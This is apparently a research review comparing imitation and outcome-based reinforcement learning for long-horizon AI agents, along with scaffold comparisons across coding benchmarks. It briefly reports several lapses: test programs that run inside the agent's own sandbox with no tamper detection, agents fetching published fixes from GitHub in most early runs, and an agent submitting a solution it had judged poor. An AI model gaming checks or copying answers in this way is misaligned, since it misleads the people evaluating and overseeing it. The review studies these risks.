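The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters. The scaffold runs the model's commands in a fresh sandbox, shows the model the output, and has it summarise its history when the context grows too long. In one kind of training task, the agent searches hundreds of saved versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, repairs the fault and proves that the repair works. A test program that the agent never sees then checks the result.

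The model first imitated solutions to synthetic tasks. It was then trained with reinforcement learning for 110 steps of 512 attempts each, about 56,000 attempts in all. A single attempt could include more than 300 tool calls.

| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks, share solved) | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (100 tasks, share solved) | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
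| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks, average partial credit) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Imitation raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by the equivalent of about five tasks, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 13. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on a single checkpoint, its score varied by roughly three tasks, so the gain from imitation is barely larger than the noise. The gain from reinforcement learning is much larger, though the 64.0% it reached was the best score among the checkpoints they tried on these same 89 tasks.

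On the longest tasks, those in Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, imitation added 4.7 points and reinforcement learning added 4.3. Reinforcement learning's share of the gain was smaller than on shorter tasks, but it should have been larger if long tasks especially need outcome training. The hardest group of tasks within Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows a similar pattern, with scores of 20%, 30% and 33% after the successive stages. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model's score rose from 58% to 78%.

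Some of that benefit came from taking more turns per task. In a breakdown of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results, the final model averaged 94, compared with 32 after imitation. It also wasted many turns. On six tasks that it failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40.

### Why the first reward failed

The first time Yang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, they rewarded an attempt only if it solved the whole task. The model improved from 43.8% to 47.2% after 30 steps but never reached the 49.4% achieved by imitation.

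They blame the lack of information in a pass-or-fail reward. If a model completes a job in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time. In such a group, an attempt that did nearly everything right receives a reward of zero, the same as one that did nothing.

Their test programs for the later run made many separate checks, so they could reward partial success. If $P$ is the number of checks that the finished work passes, the reward is

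$$r=\frac{P}{20}.$$

Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the percentage, because they had designed the checks to represent roughly equal amounts of work. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a big task gets 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 on a small task gets 0.1. The median task had only four checks, so a perfect solution to it earned 0.2. The checks apply only to the finished work, so this is outcome training, although Yang and colleagues call it a process reward.

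The failed run doesn't prove that partial credit was the decisive change, because it also used different tasks, started from the model before imitation training, and lacked a technique that keeps the training software consistent with the software that generates the attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed the reward alone. *Tmax* (2026), the source of the failed run's tasks, got good results from a simple outcome-only recipe. Its 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a higher score than much larger earlier models achieved.

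Partial credit has its own risks. In experiments with a smaller model, agents kept working longer and longer to pass a few more checks. The test program also runs inside the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing there detects tampering. The main protection was an audit before training that removed tasks with weak or exploitable checks.

### Credit assignment over hundreds of actions

Even an informative final score doesn't show which of an agent's 300 commands led to it. This is called the credit-assignment problem. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so if an agent works well for 299 steps and ruins the result on the last one, training discourages all 300 steps.

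Yang and colleagues used a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. With their settings, the credit for an action at step $t$ is

$$A_t=R-V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before the action. Suppose the critic predicts 0.20 until the agent finds the faulty version of the program, then predicts 0.35, and the final reward is 0.35. Commands up to and including the discovery get a credit of 0.15, and later ones get none.

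This is still crude, because a pointless command just before the discovery gets as much credit as the discovery. Over many attempts, though, pointless commands should come before both failures and successes, so their credit tends to cancel out.

A critic also needs training. In the failed run it started untrained, and its predictions added noise instead of removing it in 30 of the 58 recorded steps. In the successful run it had already been trained on other tasks. Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the partial-credit reward. The model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the version with a critic scored 56.2% after 10. The difference is four tasks in a very short trial, so it only weakly supports using a critic.

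Long tasks also slow down training because some attempts take much longer than others. To avoid waiting, the training software launched 560 attempts at each step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so the model got less practice at the tasks it was worst at. This may be one reason it improved so little on them.

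*Environments as Scaffold* changes the training environment to help agents succeed more often. Early in training, the environment sometimes suggests a useful next action, and later it sometimes adds information about the agent's progress. On a set of simulated science experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 3.9% to 28.9%, and training with these hints raised it to 34.4%, even though the model was tested without them. On another benchmark, some of the agents trained with hints became less likely to notice that a user's request lacked essential information. The pilot study behind the method limited attempts to 15 steps, so it provides little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

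### Imitating very long demonstrations

*KLong*, from February 2026, got most of its improvement from imitation. Its main test was PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce the work in a machine-learning paper by writing code. Another model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements. The test has 20 papers, and a full attempt can take about 12 hours.

The starting point was a base model that had already learned from examples of coding, mathematics, search and general knowledge. It scored 38.6. The developers then collected thousands of long demonstrations from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and dropped the poor ones. The demonstrations were too long for the model's context window, so they cut them up:

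1. Every piece begins with the task instructions and the part in which the agent reads the paper.
2. A stretch of the later work follows, as long as the window allows.
3. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so that the model sees how one stretch leads into the next.

The model was therefore trained on examples from the middle and end of long jobs, which collections of short demonstrations don't cover. After this training it scored 55.9, and its average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

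The developers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Waiting for complete attempts would have taken too long, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit and graded the code written by then. They raised the limit in stages, and the score was 57.3 after training with a two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six.

Imitation therefore added 17.3 points and reinforcement learning 6.7, roughly the reverse of the pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A strong teacher partly explains this. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.8 on PaperBench, so the student had a lot to copy, and the demonstrations could pass on some of what the teacher had learned from its own outcome training. The time limits may also have reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, since even the longest limit was shorter than the average attempt after imitation. The last increase in the limit brought the largest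 gain, and nobody knows whether a limit of eight or twelve hours would have brought more.

The experiment can't show how much the cutting method itself contributed, because no model was trained on the same demonstrations without it. With only 20 papers, small differences between stages are also uncertain. On other tests, reinforcement learning added little. The model went from solving 304 to 314 of the 500 real programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and from 7 to 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks.

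### Training an agent to decompose its work

In both studies, outcome training improved an agent that mostly worked in one long sequence. It can also train the decomposition itself. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same decomposition before and after such training.

Their agent can open a *branch* for a subtask and *return* to the main thread with a short report. These work like the calls and returns in the recursive models of Yang, Srebro and Li, except that a branch starts with a copy of the main context as well as its own instructions. In one example, an agent looking for a research paper used four branches to condense 107,000 tokens of work to 6,000.

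Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a 36-billion-parameter model, in several scaffolds, using the same training tasks and basic settings for each. BrowseComp-Plus contains obscure questions that take many searches to answer, and SWE-bench Verified supplied the programming tasks.

| Scaffold and window size | BrowseComp-Plus, prompted | BrowseComp-Plus, trained | SWE-bench Verified, prompted | SWE-bench Verified, trained |
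|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous context, 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| One continuous context, 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summary whenever the 32,000-token window fills | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding, 32,000 tokens, standard GRPO | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, 32,000 tokens, extra penalties | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

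Prompting the model to fold its context helped a lot when the window was small, though the folding agent could also use ten times as many tokens in total. Before training, the folding agent still did worse than an untrained agent with a large window. After training with the extra penalties, the folding agent did better than the trained large-window agent, by 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and by only three tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified.

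Decomposition and outcome training seem to have improved scores independently of each other. On BrowseComp-Plus, standard GRPO added 16.0 points to the continuous agent with a small window and 14.7 to the folding agent. Folding added 13.4 points before training and 12.1 after it. Either one alone gave a similar improvement, and using both worked much better.

Training on outcomes alone raised the score without teaching the agent to decompose its work well. With standard GRPO, the main thread on BrowseComp-Plus grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. The agent stuck to its assigned subtasks slightly less often, and the share of cases it finished within the context limit fell from 81% to 74%. Ought had warned that end-to-end training would degrade a system's parts in this way.

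Sun and colleagues corrected this with penalties for particular behaviour. An action lost all its credit if it was a failed tool call, or if it took place in the main thread, outside a turn that opened a branch, when that thread had filled more than half the window. Another model judged whether each branch had stayed within its instructions, and a branch that strayed lost a fifth of its credit. In the formula for credit, the software replaces the final reward $R$, which is 0 or 1, with

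$$\min\bigl(1,\max(0,R+Q)\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the penalty. A failed attempt already has a reward of 0, so the penalties can't lower it further. They work by withholding credit from badly organised steps in attempts that succeeded.

With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens, and the agent finished within the limit 94% of the time. It had trained with at most 10 branches, but it used an average of 33 when the researchers combined 50 questions into one job. The best-performing agent therefore learned partly from outcomes and partly from people's ideas about how to organise work. This is a partial success for process-based supervision, but the researchers did not test it without outcome training.

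Learned summaries make credit assignment harder in another way. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoldAct* that a summary determines what the agent will see later, so as training changes how the agent writes summaries, the situations it must learn to handle keep changing too. OpenAI's book-summarising project had run into a similar problem. Shao and colleagues calculate the training signals for summaries and ordinary actions separately, and also train the agent to act as it would with the full history in view.

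### A trained manager with untrained workers

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator that divides a job among many copies working in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial system in its collection whose developer discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

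Moonshot trained the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. This simplifies credit assignment, because a final answer can be right even if one subagent made a mistake, or wrong even if most did their work well. The orchestrator's reward depended mainly on the final result. Early in training, it also got credit for creating subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself, and for subagents that finished their work, to discourage it from creating lots of pointless ones. Moonshot gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero.

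On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with its team. That difference is weak evidence for the value of training the orchestrator. A single K2.5 agent that discarded old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so much of the gain may come from better use of limited context. There is also no published score for the same team with an orchestrator that was prompted but not trained for the role.

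*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running many subagents at once helps only if the orchestrator gives them tasks that don't depend on or duplicate each other. Context folding is better evidence about training a decomposition because Sun and colleagues tested the same structure both ways.

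### Where imitation alone came close

The strongest cases for imitation come from SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Lego* (2026) tested how far imitation could go without reinforcement learning, partly because few programming tasks have a working test environment. Its 32-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate stronger agents, solved 52.6% of the benchmark's tasks.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reached 57.8% by imitation with a model of the same size. Its results table includes three systems trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, which scored 58.0%, 54.6% and 48.6%. The system that scored 48.6% was more than twice as large. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists another imitation-trained model, OpenSWE-32B, with 32 billion parameters and a score of 62.4%.

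These systems differ in their starting models, scaffolds and demonstrations, so the ranking doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless. *SWE-Master* found that it helped models of different sizes. But good demonstrations mattered at least as much as adding reinforcement learning. Before-and-after comparisons support this, as reinforcement learning added 2.0 points to KLong's score on this test and 2.2 points to the score of Sun and colleagues' agent with a large context window.

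Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, took imitation furthest. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron base models on hundreds of billions of tokens about software development, including whole codebases, pull requests, build logs and records of agents at work. They then fine-tuned the models on worked examples. The larger model scored 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified without any reinforcement learning of its own.

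The same model scored 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder test of long tasks. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as length, and Singhal and colleagues didn't report results for a version with reinforcement learning for comparison. Still, a model trained by imitation can come close to the best systems on SWE-bench Verified and remain far from reliable on longer work. According to the dataset's time estimates, 455 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a person no more than an hour.

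Singhal and colleagues also tested what kind of record is worth imitating. They gave a smaller model 100 billion tokens of extra training in two versions, one with agent records and one without, and then the same fine-tuning:

| Extra training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Software records without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
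| Software records with agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Programmers' records added about a point on the first two tests, and the score on the third fell. Most of the improvement came from a small share of records in which AI agents used tools, tested changes and recovered from failures. Even pull requests and commit histories leave out most of what a programmer tried between saved versions.

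These results support imitating agents much more than imitating people. The agents that supplied the demonstrations had usually been through outcome training, and developers often kept only the agents' successful attempts. Imitating ordinary human records has not yet produced comparable results on its own.

More imitation training may also reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues cite several studies in which very long fine-tuning had this effect, and they saw it in their own work. A developer who plans to use both methods may do better to stop imitation training before the score levels off.

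### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these experiments isolates the choice between imitation and outcome training. Yang and colleagues call their starting point a base model, but it had a thinking mode that they switched off, so it had almost certainly been through reinforcement learning already. Their imitation stage also used a form of rejection sampling, which filters examples using information about outcomes. The gains of 5.6 points from imitation and 14.6 from reinforcement learning came from two further rounds of training on a model that had probably had both kinds already.

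The two rounds were also unequal, because reinforcement learning came second and used about 56,000 fresh attempts on carefully selected tasks. Nobody tested whether the imitation-trained model would also have kept improving with an equal amount of further imitation. In *KLong*, the imitation stage had the advantage of thousands of demonstrations from a much better agent.

A fairer experiment would start every version from the same base model, ideally one whose training text contains little writing by outcome-trained models. All versions would use the same scaffold, tools and time limits. Each would get the same total budget for training, including the cost of demonstrations, test programs and human judgements. The experiment would then compare at least five versions:

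- The base model with a prompted decomposition and no further training.
- A model that imitates complete human demonstrations, including dead ends.
- A model that imitates the answers of its own composed system over several rounds, with no filter for success.
- A model rewarded for steps that an overseer approves before seeing their results.
- A model rewarded for final results, starting from the same point as the others.

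The third version is closest to Christiano's 2018 proposal, and no study described here includes it. A sixth version could combine imitation with outcome training, as most developers do.

The researchers would also have to control effort at run time. The final T1 model took three times as many turns as its imitation-trained predecessor. If the earlier model could have made three attempts and voted or run its own tests, part of the gap might have closed. Comparing the two models' scores at several fixed budgets would show how much.

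The test would need about 800 tasks to reduce the standard error of the difference between two independently tested systems to 2.5 percentage points, so that a five-point difference would be two standard errors. With 89 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 7.5 points. Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces the number needed somewhat. The tasks should also range from minutes to days of human work, because the central disagreement is about whether the gap widens with task length.

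Finally, some of the tasks should have no automatic check. Using only tasks that a program can grade would favour outcome training, because that method depends on an accurate score. For a task like the iron review, the developers could train one version of the system on whatever rubric they could write and another on judgements of individual steps. Specialists who had not seen the rubric and did not know which system wrote each review would then check the finished reviews for missed trials and bad judgements.

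## Scaffolds compared around the same model, and the make-up of deployed agents

Researchers can also leave a model's weights alone and change only the scaffold around it. If the model then does better, the improvement comes from how the scaffold arranges the model's steps, the tools it provides, or luck. Published results seem to conflict. Some studies found that changing the scaffold hardly matters, while others found differences of 28 percentage points in accuracy or a factor of 100 in cost.

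### METR's comparison of four scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents, had mostly used two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics suspected that it was underestimating the models, because companies had put so much work into their own programming agents. In February 2026 METR tested two of these, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The four scaffolds work as follows:

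- **ReAct** is a single loop. The model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
- **Triframe** puts several calls behind each action. One copy of the model advises on strategy, other copies propose actions in parallel, and further copies compare the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated one.
- **Codex** is a loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.
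- **Claude Code** also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents whenever it likes, for example to search a codebase or plan its next steps.

Triframe builds a decomposition into the software, while Claude Code lets the model decide when to split off a subtask. Both commercial products also give the model much more detailed instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

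METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct and Claude Code scaffolds, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see how much the results depended on chance, it used bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, close to an even split. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages indicate which scaffold was probably better but not by how much, so METR could have missed a modest advantage.

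METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, from 8 million to 32 million per attempt, in case it had needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so Triframe's extra advisers and raters don't reliably help.

Some of the failures arose because METR's agents worked alone, whereas people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

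The mismatch may have been worse in METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI released for use in Codex. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

An agent's choices are partly random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this effect by running many combinations of model and scaffold twice without changing anything. They used seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line as its only tool.

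On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which would each take a person more than an hour, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. Switching models changed 26%.

No scaffold led consistently. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38. Claude Code should have had its best chance with this model, since Anthropic makes both. On a larger set of easier tasks with the same model, Claude Code had a lead of about two points over both other scaffolds, which was not significant. Averaged over the four models tested on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

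Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. The most likely cause is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than two on the larger set.

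Small tests can't settle questions like these. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Access to tools can also outweigh every other factor. In early runs with an internet connection, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and took the agents offline.

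### Tokens per solved task

Cost varies more than accuracy, though perhaps less than the most striking figure suggests. That figure comes from Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
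|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest gap in accuracy, eight points, amounts to four tasks. The largest gap in token use is about fortyfold, even though the agents took similar numbers of turns.

The token counts for Goose are suspiciously low. With Qwen, they average about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. An agent normally sends the model its instructions and the whole history again at every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's instructions are 800 tokens long by Liu and Han's count. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reported, but for the other two scaffolds they used a fuller count that included repeated text. They mention differences in accounting as a possible factor but consider the fortyfold ratio robust. It seems more likely that Goose's total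 left out most of the repeated text. They counted tokens the same way for OpenHands and OpenCode, and the gap between those two was 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other.

Other measurements are closer to those smaller ratios. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its own tokens, using one price list per model. The most expensive scaffold cost 3% more than the cheapest with one model and three to four times as much with another. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a test by the Belgian research institute imec, found that the choice of model and scaffold could double the cost of a solved task from $0.35 to $0.70.

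A simple scaffold doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens overall because of its growing history.

### Why some studies find large effects

The claim that scaffolds matter more than models comes from a 2026 analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. They used data from the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). For several tests, the leaderboard has results from both a scaffold made for that test and one generalist scaffold. In the best cases, the specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years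 of progress in models, because the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year.

Much of the gap comes from using a generalist scaffold as the baseline. Specialist scaffolds include knowledge of the task that people worked out in advance. CORE-Agent, for example, has instructions written specifically for reproducing the results of scientific papers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the baseline and that the specialists may be overfitted to their tests. Each of their cost curves also joins the best results that any model achieved with that scaffold, so a hundredfold gap between scaffolds may compare different models.

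On a set of data-analysis tasks, one specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, a test of general research questions, switching to a specialist scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

To compare scaffolds with models, Gundlach and colleagues predicted each test score from the test and the cost of the run. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. But cost already reveals a lot about the model. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Adjusting for cost therefore removes part of the difference between strong, expensive models and weak, cheap ones before the model's effect is measured.

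Without that adjustment, models usually matter more. Liu and Han cite a test in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. A buyer with a fixed budget may still gain a lot from a better scaffold, but someone who wants the highest possible accuracy should usually start with a better model.

The baseline also makes the largest difference in accuracy hard to interpret. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan before they act. One has a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other writes a complete plan and then carries it out. On GAIA's harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with a planning scaffold than with ReAct. But the planning scaffolds had a web search tool, while ReAct had a web browser, so their better tool may account for part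 of the gap. The 28-point figure also leaves out runs that a software fault interrupted. Counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning modes off. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan probably helps such a model more than one that already reasons at length before acting.

### Recursive language models

The strongest case for clever composition comes from inputs that are too long for a model to read. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a scaffold for such inputs that works like this:

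1. The software stores the entire input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.
2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can send any piece to another copy of the model. It can do this inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of calls.
4. The code saves the answers in further variables. The model sees a shortened printout and writes more code.
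5. The process ends when the model puts its final answer in a designated variable.

Reppert and colleagues' placebo program also handled each paragraph in a separate call, but people designed that program, whereas here the model writes its own. An ordinary agent with subagents has to write out each assignment in words, which limits it to a few assignments at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the copies. In the table, scores are out of 100.

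| System | Questions about a codebase | Questions about 1,000 documents | Classifying and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, without copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, one level of copies | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
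| Recursive scaffold, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The gains over GPT-5 alone are very large, but GPT-5 could not have read the 1,000 documents, which contain 6 to 11 million tokens, because its window holds only 272,000. OpenCode did just as well on the first two tests once the researchers put the input in a file, so most of the gain there came from letting the model look things up. Recursion helped most clearly in the last column, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. That test has only 20 questions, but the gap between 4.8 and 76.0 is too wide to be luck.

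How well recursion works also depends on the model's programming skill. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, scored 66.0 on the codebase questions without copies and 44.0 with three levels of copies. Qwen3-Coder made more coding errors than GPT-5, and each level gave it more chances to make them.

Another experiment tested long reasoning instead of long inputs, using problems made up of many interdependent subproblems. The scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The score rose from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic problems, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the scores rose to 32.0% on mathematics, 46.0% on computer science and 65.6% overall. The model could solve the subproblems, but in some subjects it needed help to identify them. Zhou and colleagues had seen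 something similar with least-to-most prompting in 2022.

Training can teach a model to use the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues had the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks three times each as a recursive model. They discarded attempts that scored zero or took only one turn, corrected common formatting mistakes, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 1,000 of the rest. The smaller model's scores in the scaffold rose by a median of 28% on tasks unlike its training tasks, and it worked more than three times as fast.

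The training was imitation, but its examples came from a much stronger model, and the filter used information about outcomes. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens improved a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on inputs of up to a million tokens. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which kind of training works better.

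### Scaffolds that don't fit the training

A model may also do worse in a scaffold that its training didn't prepare it for. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, studied this with a simulated courier who has to choose orders, manage supplies and meet deadlines. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in two ways. In ordinary outcome training, they used GRPO to reward it for increasing its earnings. In the other version, called SUPO, the model also wrote a summary of its history every eight actions and worked from that summary. They then added various kinds of memory to the scaffold and measured hourly profit:

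| Scaffold | No outcome training | Ordinary outcome training | Outcome training with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with basic memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct with MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct with OpenClaw's memory | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |
| ReAct with DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

MemoryBank, which stores past events and lessons drawn from them, helped the untrained model but lowered the model's profit after ordinary outcome training. The model trained with summaries benefited from all three kinds of memory.

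Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training taught the model to rely on the input format it had seen, so the extra notes confused it. This resembles the problem Ross and Bagnell analysed for imitators, except that here the scaffold puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, rather than an earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these profits. Not every addition hurt, since a module in which several agents reason together raised the ordinarily trained model's profit from 5.80 to 7.87.

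In this experiment, outcome training improved results more than any scaffold did. The bare model reached 5.80 with outcome training, while the best scaffold reached 3.36 without it. The best result came from training the model on outcomes in conditions similar to those it would face in its scaffold.

Imitation can also tie a model to one scaffold. OpenSWE-32B scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but, according to *Orchard* (2026), 54.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, another coding scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found that SWE-Lego's model fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 44.2% in Claude Code, and that another model fell from 49.7% to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Part of what these models learned from demonstrations was evidently how to use one particular scaffold.

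Without such training, a model can fail in a scaffold at a task it can do when given the relevant code directly. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing a missing piece of a program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 64.1% when it received the surrounding code directly. It scored 8.6% when it had to find the code and make the change within ten steps in the SWE-agent scaffold. A version fine-tuned for SWE-agent scored 39.6%. The coding step was much the same in both settings, so a model that does a short step well may still fail to combine it with searching and editing.

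Training on varied scaffolds may help. *LEGO-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning on the same starting model in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified improved in all three. DeepSeek trained one of its newest models on data with many tool formats. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes tests in eight scaffold configurations and concludes that the model isn't closely tied to any of them. But one model in the *DCAS* comparison had learned from several formats and still did worse in some scaffolds.

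### From AutoGPT to the agents of 2026

In 2023, AutoGPT ran a loop around models that OpenAI had trained mainly for conversation. Good scaffolding could still greatly improve the performance of models from the next year or so. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified when researchers put little effort into getting its best performance, and 62.2% when they put in much more.

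The basic design has changed little. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are still loops in which a model chooses an action and reads the result. Developers have added file tools, longer instructions, automatic summaries of earlier history and, in some cases, subagents. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares coding agents along 12 dimensions and treats whether the user or the model controls the loop as the most fundamental. When the model controls it, the model must find the relevant files itself instead of having the user point to them.

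Most of the recent progress on programming tasks seems to have come from the models. When Liu and Han replaced Claude Code with a version from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line made as little difference. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. This fits the expectation that scaffolds matter less once training has built the same skills into the model. Starace's results are a partial exception, since the strongest Claude model gained the most from planning scaffolds on harder questions.

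Developers have confirmed that outcome training now covers work as an agent, though they are clearer about some systems than others. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on short problems, whereas Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator fully qualifies as outcome training inside the scaffold.

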